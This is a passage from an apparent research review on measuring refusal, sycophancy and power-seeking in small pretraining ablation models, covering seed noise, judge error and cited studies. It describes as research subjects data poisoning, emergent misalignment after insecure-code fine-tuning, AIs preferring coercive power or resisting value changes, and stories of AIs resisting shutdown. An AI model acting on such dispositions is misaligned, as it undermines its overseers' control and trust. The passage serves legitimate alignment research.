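The test was already very long, at 3,212 prompts. For a rate of 52.8% on that many prompts, Miller's formula gives a standard error of at most 0.9 points. The actual standard error was almost four times that, because most of the error came from training, which the formula leaves out. Error bars calculated from the number of prompts would therefore be about a quarter as wide as they should be.

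Chang and colleagues also compared models prompt by prompt, because two models can have the same overall non-refusal rate and still fail on different prompts. They calculated the correlation between the two models' rates across all the prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the researchers divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is a measure of how well one half of its responses predicts the other half. For example, models from the same run had a raw correlation of about 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

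| Models | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, different seed | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 recipes, 1 billion parameters | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| One recipe, 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | – |
| One recipe, 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | – |
| One recipe, 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | – |

Models from different recipes correlate at 0.779, because some requests are easy for every model to refuse and others are hard for all of them. Sharing a recipe raises the correlation by only 0.032. Also sharing a pretraining run adds another 0.173, or 5.4 times as much. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

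The results at 150 and 300 million parameters are weaker evidence than those at 1 billion. They cover only one recipe, so they can't show how much recipes matter at those sizes. Some runs also continued past their planned length, and Chang and colleagues note that these runs may have had a different learning rate at the checkpoint used. Part of the difference between runs could therefore come from the training schedule instead of the seed.

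The prompts on which a model fails to refuse are so characteristic of its run that they can identify it. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other model from each run to the reference it correlated with best. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 prompts chosen at random, 98% were correct on average. They also tried to identify the recipe of runs that were not among the references, and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases (48%), far more than the 4% expected from guessing. The corpus therefore also has a detectable effect on which prompts a model fails to refuse, but a much weaker one than the run.

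For a developer comparing recipes, these correlations matter less than the variance shares because the correlations mostly reflect the run-by-item effect, which largely averages out over a test this long. Suppose a model's non-refusal rate varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. A correlation of 0.81 would leave 19% of that variance unshared, or a standard deviation of about 13 points on each prompt. Averaging over 3,212 independent prompts would reduce this to only 0.2 points. The true figure must be higher because many prompts share wording, but the run effect on the overall rate is probably the larger problem.

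The correlations matter more when a developer breaks the score down by topic. If a model from one recipe fails mostly on medical requests and a model from another fails mostly on financial ones, the difference may not come from the two corpora, because another run of the first recipe might fail on something else.

### Why fixing the seed does not remove the noise

One remedy would be to train every recipe with the same seed. People who run simulations often do this when they compare two designs, because luck that affects both equally cancels out in the difference. It would work here if a given seed pushed the refusal rate in the same direction for every recipe.

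Chang and colleagues tested a basic requirement of this idea by repeating one of DataDecide's runs twice with its original seed. The new runs started from the same weights and used the same corpus in the same order. After assistant training, models from different runs with this seed had a correlation of 0.844 (95% interval 0.835 to 0.853). For the same corpus, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run. Reusing the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two correlations.

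The seed has so little control because it does not fix everything that happens during training. A GPU performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary. The GPU rounds each result, so a different order can change the last digits of a sum. Two runs with the same seed can therefore have very slightly different weights after one step, and the gap grows as later steps build on that difference. Chang and colleagues found that their same-seed runs began to separate at the first step. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the distance between their weights was already about 85% of the distance between runs with different seeds, and by the end it was about 94%.

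The repeated runs predicted text as well as the originals. After the early part of training, their loss on text outside the training data stayed within about 0.01 of the average for DataDecide's three runs. However, they had different weights and differed in which requests they refused.

The researchers also trained one run that shared only its starting weights with an earlier run and one that shared only its data order. Pairs that shared starting weights had a correlation of 0.822, as did pairs that shared data order, while pairs that shared neither had 0.823. This result is more relevant to a comparison of two corpora, because using the same seed can give both models the same starting weights but not the same documents in the same order.

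These experiments used one corpus, and the reruns repeated one seed. They measured which prompts the models refused, so they don't directly show how much the overall refusal rate changes between repeats of a run. Still, a seed seems unlikely to determine the overall rate when it has so little influence on the individual responses. Fixing the seed across recipes does no harm, but a developer who does so should expect nearly as much noise as if the seed varied.

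Assistant training was much easier to reproduce. Chang and colleagues repeated it on 12 models with the same base model and seed, changing only how they spread the first stage over the GPUs. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999, and every model's average non-refusal rate moved by less than 1 point. Hardware noise therefore seems to matter mainly in pretraining, which is far longer and starts from random weights.

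### Judge errors and assistant training

WildGuard missed many refusals, so the raw non-refusal rates are too high. Two of the researchers labelled 400 responses from across the 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard had identified 98% of the responses they considered non-refusals, but they agreed with only about 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%).

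The correction barely changes the variance shares, because it multiplies every model's rate by roughly the same factor and so shrinks the signal and the noise together. The 3.5 and 3.44 points are both on the judge's scale. On the corrected scale, each would be roughly 1.8 points, and their ratio would still be about 1.

This assumes that the judge has the same error rate on models from every recipe. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the rate differs, but they had only about 16 labelled responses per recipe and say that this is too few to show that the rates are equal. If models trained on one corpus phrase their refusals unusually and WildGuard misses more of them, part of the recipe's 49% comes from a difference in style.

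It is also not always clear what counts as a refusal. In 28 cases, one of the two researchers called a response a refusal and the other called it harmless compliance. The same researcher chose refusal in 27 of them. A stricter or looser definition would change the corrected average.

The judge's errors could also have inflated the correlations between models from the same run, because those models often give nearly identical responses and the judge may mislabel both. To check this, the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Pairs from the same run still correlated more strongly than pairs from different runs. The gap was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The interval for the human-label gap runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is real in these models but its size is uncertain.

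Assistant training is the main obstacle to applying these results to base models. All 150 models had learned from the same examples to decline requests, whereas a disposition test on a base model compares the probabilities of two actions before any such training. The shared examples could have made the runs more alike, or they could have magnified small differences between the base models. Chang and colleagues mention research by Lu and colleagues (2026) that supports the second possibility. Branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their text refused alike after the first stage of assistant training but differently once the training was complete.

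Testing base models would remove one source of noise, since they have no assistant-training seed. If assistant training passes on differences between recipes and between runs in equal proportion, the recipe would account for 49/81 of the remaining variance, or about 60%.

### Base models trained with many seeds

No published study appears to have measured refusal, sycophancy or power-seeking choices in base models of this size across pretraining seeds. Souly and colleagues used three seeds in their poisoning experiments, but they tested a behaviour they had planted. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining seeds included no model trained to refuse. The available evidence on base models comes from tests of ability and social bias.

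Researchers noticed the problem before the current generation of models. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) found that models differing only in their seed can be almost equally accurate yet disagree on individual predictions and on measured biases. Also in 2022, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT trained with different seeds. BERT is an older type of language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. According to Chang and colleagues' review of this work, measures of bias shifted with the pretraining seed.

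The same review describes a result that seems to conflict with the findings on refusal. Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that changing the pretraining seed affected BERT models' predictions on a task less than changing the fine-tuning seed did. For refusal, Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run mattered much more than the later seed. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT usually adds a new output layer with random weights, while the later seed in the refusal experiments controlled only the order of the examples. It may also matter that the BERT tasks have correct answers, which push different runs towards the same predictions.

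The closest evidence for small ablation models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended an existing family of models to ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same corpus of about 300 billion tokens, and each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. The two largest sizes fall within the usual range for ablation models.

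Accuracy was generally stable across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers, models more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, on four tests where all the models did better than chance. They found only two, both with 410 million parameters. In both runs the training loss had risen suddenly and then recovered. A developer can see such a spike in the training record and repeat the run, so the problem is fairly manageable. But two of the ten runs at that size is a high proportion, and someone who trained a single model and looked only at its final score would not know whether it was unusual.

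Stable accuracy hid a lot of disagreement about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between seeds ended at a kappa of about 0.5. On four-option questions with 25% chance agreement, two models at that level choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. They get similar scores but give different answers to roughly three questions in eight.

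Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Over the same later period, each model's answers became steadily more like its own final answers. Runs can therefore disagree while each looks increasingly stable, and checkpoint noise is then a poor guide to noise between runs. On capability tests, the differences largely cancel in the total score because each run gains on some questions and loses on others. They could also cancel in a disposition score, but the refusal results suggest that some variation between runs remains.

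Tice and colleagues say that training is stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* supports this for average accuracy but not for individual answers, and even less for social bias, which is a tendency and so closer to a disposition than what the other tests measure. Van der Wal and colleagues used three gender tests, which measure grammatical agreement, how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence, and how often it prefers male words. Scores on the bias measures varied widely between seeds.

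Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the variation reflects small or badly written sets of questions rather than real differences in how biased the models are. This is plausible, but they did not check it. One could do so by splitting each test in half at random. If runs that score high on one half also tend to score high on the other, the runs really do differ in something that the test measures. If not, the variation comes from peculiar responses to single items, and a longer test would reduce it. Disposition tests for small models face the same uncertainty, and the same check would work for them.

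Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, also found signs that runs learn different things. When they averaged the outputs of several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, the combined prediction had a lower loss than a single model. Three models together did better than their estimate for an infinitely large single model trained on the same text. Averaging would gain nothing if every run had learned the same thing. Changing only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that sharing just one of the two does not make runs more alike. However, Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens, repeated many times, so their models may have differed more than ordinary ablation models would.

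### Effects that change sign with the seed

Developers often want to know whether a change to training helps, so the noise in the size of an improvement matters as well as the noise in a score. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, measured this noise in models with 3 billion parameters, somewhat larger than usual for ablations. They trained some models on artificial sequences of matching brackets for 500 steps before ordinary pretraining, and compared each with a model that skipped this stage. For one corpus, they repeated the whole comparison with three seeds, using 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining each time.

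| Change caused by the bracket training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten capability tests (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test, overall (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Grammar test, quantifiers only (points) | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| Loss when repeating an earlier list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The effect of the bracket training on the average of ten tests was very steady across the three seeds, so any one of them would have led to the right conclusion. On the grammar test, a researcher with only the third seed would have reported a gain of almost a point, and one with only the first would have reported a small loss. Neither result would have meant much, because grammar scores without the bracket training ranged over 1.6 points across seeds. Scores on the part of the test about quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") changed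 by far more, in both directions.

The grammar test is relevant because it works much like a disposition test. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Disposition tests with this format won't necessarily be as noisy, but the format does nothing to prevent it. The effect changed sign even though the two models in each comparison shared a seed.

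Relying on a single checkpoint made the results less reliable. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the bracket training on four corpora at three model sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion parameters. For each of the 12 combinations, they compared the effect at the final checkpoint with the average effect over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The two agreed on the direction of the effect in all 12 cases for the average of the capability tests, but in only six for the grammar test. At 500 million parameters on one corpus, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points, while the six-checkpoint average showed a loss of 0.3.

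Repeating a comparison on different corpora can partly make up for a lack of seeds, because each comparison requires new training runs. The loss on repeating an earlier list fell in all 12 comparisons, even though it rose for one of the three seeds on the corpus in the table. If the bracket training did nothing and each comparison were an independent coin toss, 12 improvements out of 12 would happen about once in 4,096 attempts. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore base their claim about this ability on all 12 comparisons rather than the three seeds. A developer could similarly test a new safety filter by applying it to several corpora and checking whether refusal changes in the same direction each time. To learn which of two particular corpora produces a more compliant model, the developer would need more runs on those two corpora.

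## The case that some dispositions appear only in larger models

Suppose a developer trains four 400-million-parameter models on each of two corpora, tests all eight on the same power-seeking questions, and finds no difference between the corpora. With several runs per corpus, an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the result. The corpora may have the same effect at every model size, or their effects may differ only in larger models. The latter could happen because small models never acquire the tendency, perhaps because it depends on ideas they can't represent. It could also happen because small models have the tendency but can't follow the questions, so they mostly guess. Better questions can reveal the tendency only if the small models have it.

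### How guessing shrinks a difference

Guessing pulls every score towards 50%. Suppose a model understands a share c of two-option items and chooses the power-seeking action on a share t of those. On the rest it guesses, and picks each action half the time. Its score is then:

observed score = c × t + (1 − c) × 50%

If models from two recipes understand the same share of items, the guessing term is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. A true gap D between the recipes therefore becomes:

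observed gap = c × D

Tice and colleagues found a gap of about 36 points at 6.9 billion parameters when they added documents about well-behaved AI. If the true scores were 45% and 9%, small models that had the same tendencies but understood only a fifth of the items (c = 0.2) would score 49% and 41.8%. The gap would shrink to 7.2 points, and both scores would look much like chance.

Detecting a smaller gap takes more test items, because the part of the standard error that comes from items falls only with the square root of their number. A gap c times as large takes about 1/c² times as many items, or 25 times as many when c is 0.2 and 100 times as many when c is 0.1. In the example, the factor is closer to 37 because scores near 50% vary more from item to item than a score of 9% does.

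The developer may also need more training runs, depending on where the noise between runs comes from. If a seed changes the tendency itself, guessing shrinks that noise by the same factor as the gap, so a longer test is enough. But a seed may instead change how the model guesses, such as how strongly it prefers the longer answer, and that noise doesn't shrink. The standard error between single models in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment was about 4.9 points. With that much noise, a gap of 36 points would be obvious, but a gap of 7.2 points could easily be chance.

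The gap shrinks in this way even if guesses don't split evenly. If models that don't understand an item choose the power-seeking action 60% of the time, perhaps because its wording is more common, the 60% cancels just as the 50% did. But poor comprehension can also create a false difference between recipes if they differ in c. Suppose two recipes both produce a true score of 10%, but models from one understand 20% of the items and models from the other 50%. With even guessing, they score 42% and 30%. A developer would see a 12-point difference in power-seeking, though the models differ only in comprehension.

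### Checking comprehension with matched items

A developer can estimate c by pairing each disposition item with a matched item that has a right answer. The matched item has the same scenario and the same two actions, and only the question differs. In the invented item about a backup system due to be switched off tonight, the disposition question is what the system does. The matched question could be which action leaves a copy of the system running tomorrow. Half of the matched items should use the reverse question, which action leaves no copy running. Otherwise, a model that simply favours the words about copying would appear to understand every item.

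If a model understands a share c of the matched items and guesses on the others, its accuracy a is c + (1 − c)/2, which gives:

c = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 60% means that the model understands only a fifth of the items (c = 0.2). Dividing the observed gap by c then gives only a rough estimate of the true gap. With 400 matched items, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% interval for c runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. An observed gap of 7.2 points could therefore correspond to a true gap anywhere from 24 to 69 points, before allowing for error in the observed gap itself.

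The control is more useful for interpreting a null result. If c is 0.8 and two recipes still score the same, the models probably don't differ in the tendency. If c is close to zero, equal scores are not evidence about whether they differ. The estimate is still somewhat too high, since a model may answer a matched question by matching words without understanding the situation. It also treats understanding as all or nothing.

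Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) use a similar control in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They give a model each multiple-choice question both alone and after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measure sycophancy only on the questions that the model answers correctly when they are asked alone. Another version only mentions that B is one of the options, which separates the effect of a claim from the effect of seeing the letter.

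That filter works for their models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it would let through many lucky guesses from models of ablation size. If a small model scores 30% on four-option questions, it knows about 7% of the answers and guesses another 23% correctly, so nearly four fifths of the questions that pass the filter are lucky guesses. Using easier questions or comparing whole answers instead of letters would help.

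Nobody seems to have measured c for disposition items at ablation sizes, but related tests suggest it would be low. Van der Wal and colleagues' models, none larger than 410 million parameters, stayed at chance on harder tasks. *BeDiscovER* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand connections within a text, includes tests on the words "just" and "otherwise". Performance on these tests improved sharply above about 2 billion parameters. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt did not always help small and medium models, so a longer explanation may not help a small model follow a difficult item. Short scenarios with everyday vocabulary are a safer choice.

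### Acting on what documents describe

Some corpora show a behaviour and others only describe it. A model can imitate a transcript of an assistant refusing a request, but it has to turn an article stating that assistants refuse such requests into behaviour. Model size appears to matter a good deal for this step.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models act on descriptions they have seen only in training. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. A prompt then named the chatbot and asked it a question in English, without mentioning German. Repeating a single description hundreds of times failed. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. When the researchers paraphrased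 each description in 300 ways, the same model reached 17%. They also added examples of other chatbots' behavior. With both the paraphrases and the examples in the training data, accuracy rose with model size in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families.

Berglund and colleagues then tested recall and behavior separately. Even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot was supposed to do when given a new prompt, but they were much worse at doing it. This was partly because they were less capable at the tasks themselves, since smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the task description. The smallest GPT-3 model is usually estimated at about 350 million parameters, so this is one of the few results here from models as small as those used in ablations. However, it comes from fine-tuning finished base models, now several generations old, on a small artificial dataset.

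Later experiments extended the finding to other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models pieced together a fact from scattered clues, and work in which models trained always to take the risky option could report that they were risky. The closest recent evidence on model size comes from *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether documents about an AI's motives shape what it later does.

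Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Depending on its motive, the clerk either picks the cheapest crew or follows a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and turn-taking that never mentions cost. They midtrained base models on documents about clerks with one of these motives, or on unrelated text. They then gave every model general instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples fit both motives. The test used cases where the charter and the lowest price pointed to different crews.

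| Model | Midtraining tokens | Charter choices after charter documents | After unrelated text | After profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 23% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% |

The 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed, including at 1 million and 5 million tokens, where it chose the charter crew 10% to 12% of the time whichever documents were used. The 12-billion-parameter model was already choosing the charter crew 49% of the time after 19 million tokens, so too small a dose doesn't explain the smaller model's null result.

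Nearly every figure comes from one training run, but the larger effects look too big to be luck. Baines and colleagues trained several models on different amounts of unrelated text, and the spread in their rates, from 18% to 29% at 12 billion parameters and from 26% to 43% at 27 billion, gives a rough idea of the noise. At the 50-million-token dose, the charter documents raised the rate over unrelated text by 43 points in the 12-billion model and 36 points in the 27-billion model. The 7-point difference is within the noise, so the table provides no evidence that the effect kept growing between the two sizes.

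In Baines and colleagues' experiment, even the smallest models, with 4 billion parameters, could evidently read the lists of crews and apply the rules. When all 8,192 examples favoured the charter, they made the charter choice in 94 to 96% of the test cases. But models that had never seen the charter documents did equally well, so they must have learned the rules from the examples. We still don't know whether the small model absorbed the documents and failed to use them, as in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, or never absorbed them. Baines and colleagues quizzed the 110-billion-parameter model on the charter's clauses, and giving the 4-billion-parameter model the same quiz would help to settle this.

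One result suggests that the documents had some effect. When 2% of the examples openly favoured the charter, the 4-billion-parameter model with 50 million tokens of charter documents chose the charter crew 26% of the time, against 11% with unrelated text. Each rate covers 3,000 decisions, so test sampling alone can't explain the 15-point difference, but chance variation between training runs could. If the difference is real, the documents made the model quicker to learn the charter without making it follow the charter unprompted, so a developer who tested only unprompted behaviour would miss the effect.

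Choosing the cheapest crew may also be easier for a small model to learn than following the charter, because it takes one comparison, while the charter requires several checks in a fixed order. With unrelated documents, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the cheapest crew 79 to 84% of the time. That left little room for the profit documents to raise the rate, so the model's lack of response to them is weak evidence.

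The results from before the 8,192 examples show how formatting failures can be mistaken for a disposition. After 50 million tokens of midtraining and the general instruction training, the 4-billion-parameter model made charter choices in 13% of cases if it had read charter documents and 1% if it had read unrelated text. This gap is not clear evidence of an effect, because 94% of the replies from the model that read unrelated text were unusable. The model that read profit documents made more charter choices than the one that read charter documents, 16%, because more of its replies were readable. Among replies that picked either the charter crew or the cheapest one, the charter share was about 59% after charter documents and 53% after profit documents. At 5 million tokens, the order was reversed.

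These models are at least four times as large as the usual ablation model. It would be surprising if documents that had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model affected a 400-million-parameter one, but nobody has tested this, and pretraining on a corpus from the start may work differently from adding documents near the end. Small models may also learn more easily from examples of behaviour than from claims about it. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, which even 600-million-parameter models learned from, were examples of behaviour. Even at 12 billion parameters, Baines and colleagues found that documents without worked examples of charter decisions raised the charter rate from 22% to only 37%, while the full set raised it to 65%. An ablation experiment is therefore more likely to detect a difference between corpora in how AI systems are shown behaving than in what writers claim about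 them.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it began to express hostile intentions when answering unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It concerns how a finished model generalises from fine-tuning, not what it learned from its pretraining corpus, but it is one of the few tendencies researchers have measured across a very wide range of model sizes.

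In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. For every model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The test had 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as power-seeking, deception and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model rated the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned).

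Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the drop in rating was 0.67 across 13 models, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The trend depends largely on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models showed almost no effect. For some models, significance depended on the seed. Llama-3.1-70B's rating fell by 2.06 points with one seed, which was significant, and by 0.99 points with the other, which was not.

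The second part of the study contradicts a simple size threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly more misaligned, including those far below 200 billion parameters, although the larger ones changed more (a correlation of 0.90). Reckless medical advice is close in meaning to questions about harming people, while insecure code is not. So smaller models do generalise from bad examples, but apparently mainly to questions close in meaning to those examples. This suggests comparing corpora by testing small models on situations like those the corpora contain. For example, a corpus with many stories of AI systems resisting shutdown is more likely to affect a small model's answers about shutdown than its answers about bribery.

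There is very little evidence from models below 4 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger models were *less* misaligned. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect. Its model sizes overlap only the top of the ablation range, and it doesn't settle whether some dispositions appear only in larger models.

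This kind of test may also not transfer to ablation models at all. Models that began with better ratings lost more during insecure-code training, which Schreiber and Goldstein take as a sign that the training wears away existing alignment. A small base model fresh from pretraining has had no alignment training, so it may have no such alignment to lose. Their test format could still be useful, because finishing a sentence such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" is easier for a small model than choosing between two long options. But a judge has to rate the completions and can make errors. Two judges agreed only moderately when they rated the same 100 completions.

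### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has the longest record of measurements across model sizes, and the results conflict. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a language model to write large numbers of test questions, including some in which the user states an opinion. Larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on three of Perez and colleagues' question sets, which covered philosophy, politics and language processing research. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

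These results are out of date for current models, and they don't show that the tendency itself grows with model size. To agree with a user, a model has to connect the opinion in the prompt with the right option. Suppose that models of every size side with the user on every question they understand, and guess between two options on the rest. If they understand a fraction c of the questions, they agree with the user (1 + c)/2 of the time. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as models grow, agreement rises from 60% to 80% although the tendency hasn't changed. Matched questions about only which option the user would prefer could separate understanding from the tendency to agree, and would be easy to add.

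*When Context Misleads* (2026) fits this reading. In the Qwen3 family of base models, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt but were also more easily misled by false ones. Using context well and being misled by it may depend partly on the same ability. If so, a small model's low sycophancy score may mean only that it makes little use of what the user has written.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite trend in small open models that score pictures of fantasy characters, where the smaller models were more sycophantic. The correlation between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size was −0.96, but the reported statistics match a sample of only six models. A small model might also give an inflated score because it interprets the picture poorly, not because it is disposed to please. Lack of ability would then raise measured sycophancy, the opposite of its effect on opinion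 questions.

Other studies disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. Yao and colleagues cite the blogger nostalgebraist, who reran one of Perez and colleagues' tests in 2023 and found OpenAI's base models barely sycophantic or not at all. They also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), whose base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, and Gupta and colleagues (2026), who concluded that base models "barely cave". Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers, because that count depends both on how far a claim moves a model and on how firmly the model held its answer.

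A model's lead and the push from a user's claim can be measured separately. The lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead. The suggested answer overtakes the model's own only if the push exceeds the lead. If a small model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, its lead is ln 3, or 1.1. If a larger model gives them 90% and 3%, its lead is ln 30, or 3.4. The same push of 1.5 would change the small model's answer but not the larger one's. Counting changed answers would therefore make the small model seem more sycophantic when it was only less sure of its answer.

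With this measure, Yao and colleagues found that a claim placed before the question moved every base model they tested, and that a professor's claim moved them more than one from a person described as usually wrong. Giving up an answer after the user objects, by contrast, was largely absent from base models and present in every model with assistant training. So a corpus could influence the first form of sycophancy before assistant training, at least at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but mostly not the second. A developer working with base ablation models would do better to test claims in the prompt than objections in a conversation. The push would suit small models because it is continuous and allows for weak answers, but a model that knows almost none of the answers has no firm preference for the correct ones that a claim could weaken.

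Conversations add a practical problem because some replies may be unusable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested whether models drop correct answers about mathematics and medicine under pressure, and had to discard replies in which the model had started inventing its own questions. Base models did this especially often. If this filter removes more replies from one recipe's models than from another's, the recipes are no longer being compared on the same questions.

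### Coherent preferences

A single power-seeking score makes most sense if a model's choices are consistent. If a model prefers money to influence, influence to safety and safety to money, its score depends heavily on which pairs the test includes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how often such cycles occur. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders.

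Three options give three pairwise choices and eight possible patterns, of which two are circular. Random choices would therefore be circular 25% of the time. The rate fell steeply as capability rose, to below 1% for the most capable models. More capable models also gave more decisive answers, and a single numerical scale of values predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues note that decisiveness alone could reflect "merely random arrangements", so the drop in circular choices matters more.

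The study ordered the models by MMLU accuracy, not parameter count. This makes it hard to say where an ablation model would fall, since its MMLU score may be no better than chance. The preference test also requires a letter as the answer, so a small model might look incoherent only because it can't use the format. Nobody appears to have tested ablation models with a version that compares whole answers.

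Coherence can also depend on training data, even among models of the same size and similar ability. Baines and colleagues applied a related measure to GLM-4.5-Air and found that midtraining made its preferences less decisive and less consistent between option orders, while its MMLU score barely changed. A developer should therefore measure coherence for each training recipe rather than assume that models of equal size are equally coherent.

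In Mazeika and colleagues' study, preferences for outcomes that give an AI non-coercive power were moderately strong and neither rose nor fell with capability. Preferences for coercive power mostly fell as capability increased, and so did willingness to have one's values changed later. A general rule that dispositions emerge with size would therefore be wrong for non-coercive power-seeking, and the study gives no particular reason to expect smaller models to lack it.

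Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar values, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If that holds for models trained on different recipes, the differences between recipes could narrow as models grow. A gap between two corpora at 400 million parameters might then be real but of little use for predicting a large model. But small models could also look different from one another just because their answers are noisier, and a study of finished models from different companies can't separate the two explanations.

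### Whether simple texts work better on small models

Small models could also respond *more* strongly than large ones to certain texts. A story in which an AI never seizes power, despite having every chance to, is consistent with both a trustworthy AI and one that is waiting for a better moment. A small model may learn only that AIs in stories behave well. A much larger one might represent both possibilities, or recognise the story as artificial text written to improve its behaviour. A corpus of simple synthetic stories could then look very effective in an ablation experiment but have much less effect on the large model the developer cares about.

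The available experiments don't show this pattern. Baines and colleagues' synthetic documents worked better on larger models, and Souly and colleagues' poisoning worked about equally well at every size. Neither experiment is a direct test, because a charter for assigning ships' crews doesn't suggest a hidden motive, and a trigger followed by gibberish expresses no motive at all. A direct test would train models of several sizes on the same simple stories and on more detailed ones in which an AI passes up realistic opportunities over many years. If the worry is right, the simple stories would lose their effect as model size increased, while the detailed ones would keep more of theirs.

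## How large the effects of pretraining data are

Noise between training runs matters most when the difference being measured is small. A seed that shifts a score by three points can hide a four-point difference between two web corpora, but not a 36-point one. Tice and colleagues found a 36-point difference when they changed what the training data contained about AI systems.

### Adding and removing text about AI

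The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text and then on about 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which the researchers price at about $35,000.

One model trained on the unmodified corpus. For another, the researchers used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The remaining two models trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of their training tokens, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

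The test has 4,174 two-option items. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 items that came from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 items came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the documents. The table gives the share of items on which each model chose the misaligned action.

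| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

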